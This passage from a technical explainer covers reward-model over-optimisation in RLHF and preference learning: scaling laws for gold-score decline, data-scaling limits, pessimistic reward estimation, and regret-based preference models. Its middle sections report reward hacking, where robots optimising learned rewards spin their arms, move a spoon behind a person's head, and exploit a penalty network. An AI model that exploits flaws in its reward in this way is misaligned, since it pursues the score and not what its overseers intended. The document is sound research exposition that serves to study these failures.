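The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, that is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 responses:

| Responses generated | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
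| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall later. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Over-optimisation did not start noticeably earlier when the language model being optimised had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion.

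Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true quality by itself. Suppose the fitted reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing responses with higher scores then still raises true quality on average, but only half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

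Collecting new comparisons during training should therefore help, as it did in Pong. If k rounds of reinforcement learning each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same from round to round, the formula gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh data would thus add βd log k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k because the predicted gain grows without limit.

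DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4-judged win rates. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not solve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

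### How much the comparisons can buy

The 2022 curves do not give a clear rule for the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

Their theory treats each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. The gain over a model that ignores rewards is then at most

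σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so one can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. For normal draws, the best is only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. For the part with K, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

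Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses comes close to this limit. This holds even when the comparison results follow the Bradley–Terry model instead of always favouring the better response, because each response appears in many comparisons and the errors average out.

Returns to data diminish quickly under this law. If 1% of responses are relevant, the limit is 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000. The law also suggests raising K, the permitted KL divergence, by the same amount as log M, so ten times as much data would justify an increase of only about 2.3.

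The theory explains why gains level off, but not why quality falls. In the proof, unlike in real reward models, the fitted reward of each response is its expected true reward given the comparisons. The expected true reward of any policy then equals its expected fitted reward, so a larger K can never make the optimised policy worse on average.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on new prompts. They then fitted four curves to these peaks. The table shows the share of the variation that each curve explained:

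| Reward model | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

They drew each noisy label from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The gain still grew very slowly with M, but the fit was looser. For the smallest model, log M fit slightly better than √log M, but the difference was not statistically significant. With noiseless labels, √log M fit significantly better for the two larger models.

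The experiment therefore gives strong evidence of diminishing returns and weaker evidence for the square root. These fits measure only the shape of the curve, so a curve can fit well even if noise greatly reduced the reward. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, and the added variety may explain some of the gain. The researchers also used the gold score to find each peak, whereas a developer without that score would have to guess when to stop.

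### Caution where data are thin

Over-optimisation can happen with linear rewards too, and the cautious method of Zhu and colleagues, introduced earlier, guards against it. Their analysis begins with a bound on the error of the maximum-likelihood fit. Let e be the error in the weights, dᵢ the difference in features for comparison i, and m the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/n) Σᵢ (e·dᵢ)² ≤ C (m + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n),

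where C is a constant and γ shrinks as the permitted size of the rewards grows. The left-hand side is the average squared error in the margins of the pairs people compared. It can be tiny even if the weights are badly wrong in a direction that those pairs rarely varied.

Suppose people compare two new options, A and B, with an existing option whose reward we set to 0. A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0. A wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons, which gives a fitted reward of 1.00. B has only four comparisons and wins three by luck, which gives a fitted reward of log 3 = 1.10, so maximising the fitted reward picks B.

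B wins at least three of its four comparisons 31% of the time, and more data about A would not change that. A wider search makes the problem worse, because with ten options like B, at least one would win at least three comparisons 98% of the time.

The cautious method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each fitted reward. In this example the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. A penalty of 4/√(number of comparisons) is about two standard errors when the votes are fairly even:

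| Option | Comparisons | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Worst plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.00 | −0.90 |

The method now picks A. In general, the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the fitted ones. Zhu and colleagues measure features relative to a reference, here the existing option, because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

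If the true weights lie inside the ellipsoid, the chosen option's true reward falls short of the truly best option's by at most twice the best option's penalty, or 0.25 in the example. The chosen option's true reward is at least its worst plausible reward, which is at least the best option's worst plausible reward because the method picks the option for which this value is highest. The best option's worst plausible reward is in turn below its true reward by at most twice its penalty. The bound is therefore small when the data cover the best option well, even if they cover bad options poorly.

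If B had been the better option, the method would probably not have chosen it after four comparisons, because B's fitted reward would have had to exceed 2.87, which corresponds to winning about 95% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model serves a similar purpose, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Gao and colleagues found little benefit from this penalty. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Averaging the scores of several networks, as in the 2017 study, does not ensure a cautious estimate either, because one very high score can outweigh two low ones.

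### Accurate rewards, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked for rewards that predict new comparisons well but produce bad behaviour. They used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards, and trained each reward network on 52,326 comparisons:

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
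|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad behaviour a higher score than the behaviour trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the learned reward and not the optimiser. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the recorded data.

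In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. The spoon should be close to the mouth, so a simplified true reward is −|x|. Almost all the recorded runs approached from the front, where |x| = x, so the reward −x ranked them as well as −|x| did, even though −x keeps rising as the spoon moves back past the mouth.

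This mistake can also happen with a linear reward, such as ax + b|x|. Data from in front of the face, where x > 0, determine only the sum a + b, so −x and −|x| fit equally well. The cautious method would avoid the back of the head, because some plausible weights give it a low reward. But if x were the only feature, the fitted reward would favour positions behind the head with little uncertainty about its weight, so caution about the weight would not help.

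The data were less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. That number equals the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, and the 1,770 test pairs came from 60 other runs. The test runs were of the same kind as the training runs, so the test could not reveal the reward model's errors on behaviour that appeared only during optimisation. Accuracy on recorded pairs had a similar limitation in the controller studies.

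Noisy answers made the behaviour worse without always lowering test accuracy. Removing irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. Missing information also did harm. When the reward network could not observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even without observing the food.

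Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot directly for moving away from the training data. Performance got even worse, because the robot learned to exploit the network that calculated the penalty.

### What does a clip comparison measure?

The 2017 formula assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. The alternative that Knox and colleagues proposed, judging a clip by its decisions, uses *regret*, the amount of future reward lost through poor decisions. When actions have predictable results, it is

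regret = value of the starting position − (reward in the clip + value of the final position),

where the value of a position is the most reward one can still collect from it.

Suppose a delivery van loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the van wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

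Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with rewards in dollars and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave, so even the regret model left most of the variation unexplained. Both models led to nearly optimal driving when there were enough comparisons, but the regret model did so more often when there were few.

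Part of the advantage comes from information that is lost when rewards are summed. Adding two points to every step changes the van's reward per step from −1 to +1. If the clips are equally long, the difference in their total rewards stays the same, so the summed-reward model cannot distinguish the two reward functions. But with +1 per step, the best plan is to drive around for ever. Christiano and colleagues avoided this issue by removing early endings from their tasks.

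*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the model is fitted as if they judged by summed reward. The network then learns approximately the *optimal advantage*, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. It is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest.

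Using it as a reward does surprisingly little harm. If it is exactly right, the highest possible total is 0, and a policy reaches that total only by always choosing a best action. The best behaviour is therefore the same as under the true reward, which may explain why the summed-reward assumption has worked so well in practice.

Small errors can still matter over a long task. If a route that returns to its starting point has a slightly positive total reward, an optimiser can collect unlimited reward by repeating it forever. If every such route has a negative total, the optimiser will favour finishing, even when it should keep going. In just 75 of 1,080 runs with synthetic preferences, treating the advantage as a reward gave a different result from choosing the action with the highest advantage. This explanation correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75 runs. Adding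 steps with zero reward after the end of each task reduced the errors but did not remove them.

The same question applies to chatbots, which developers usually train to maximise the reward of each response separately, even though a response affects the rest of the conversation. This method ignores later turns if raters judge only the immediate result. It is correct if they judge by regret, meaning whether the response was the best choice at that point, because their judgement then already includes its effect on later turns. However, raters can do this only if they can recognise a good decision, which is harder when they know less about the task.
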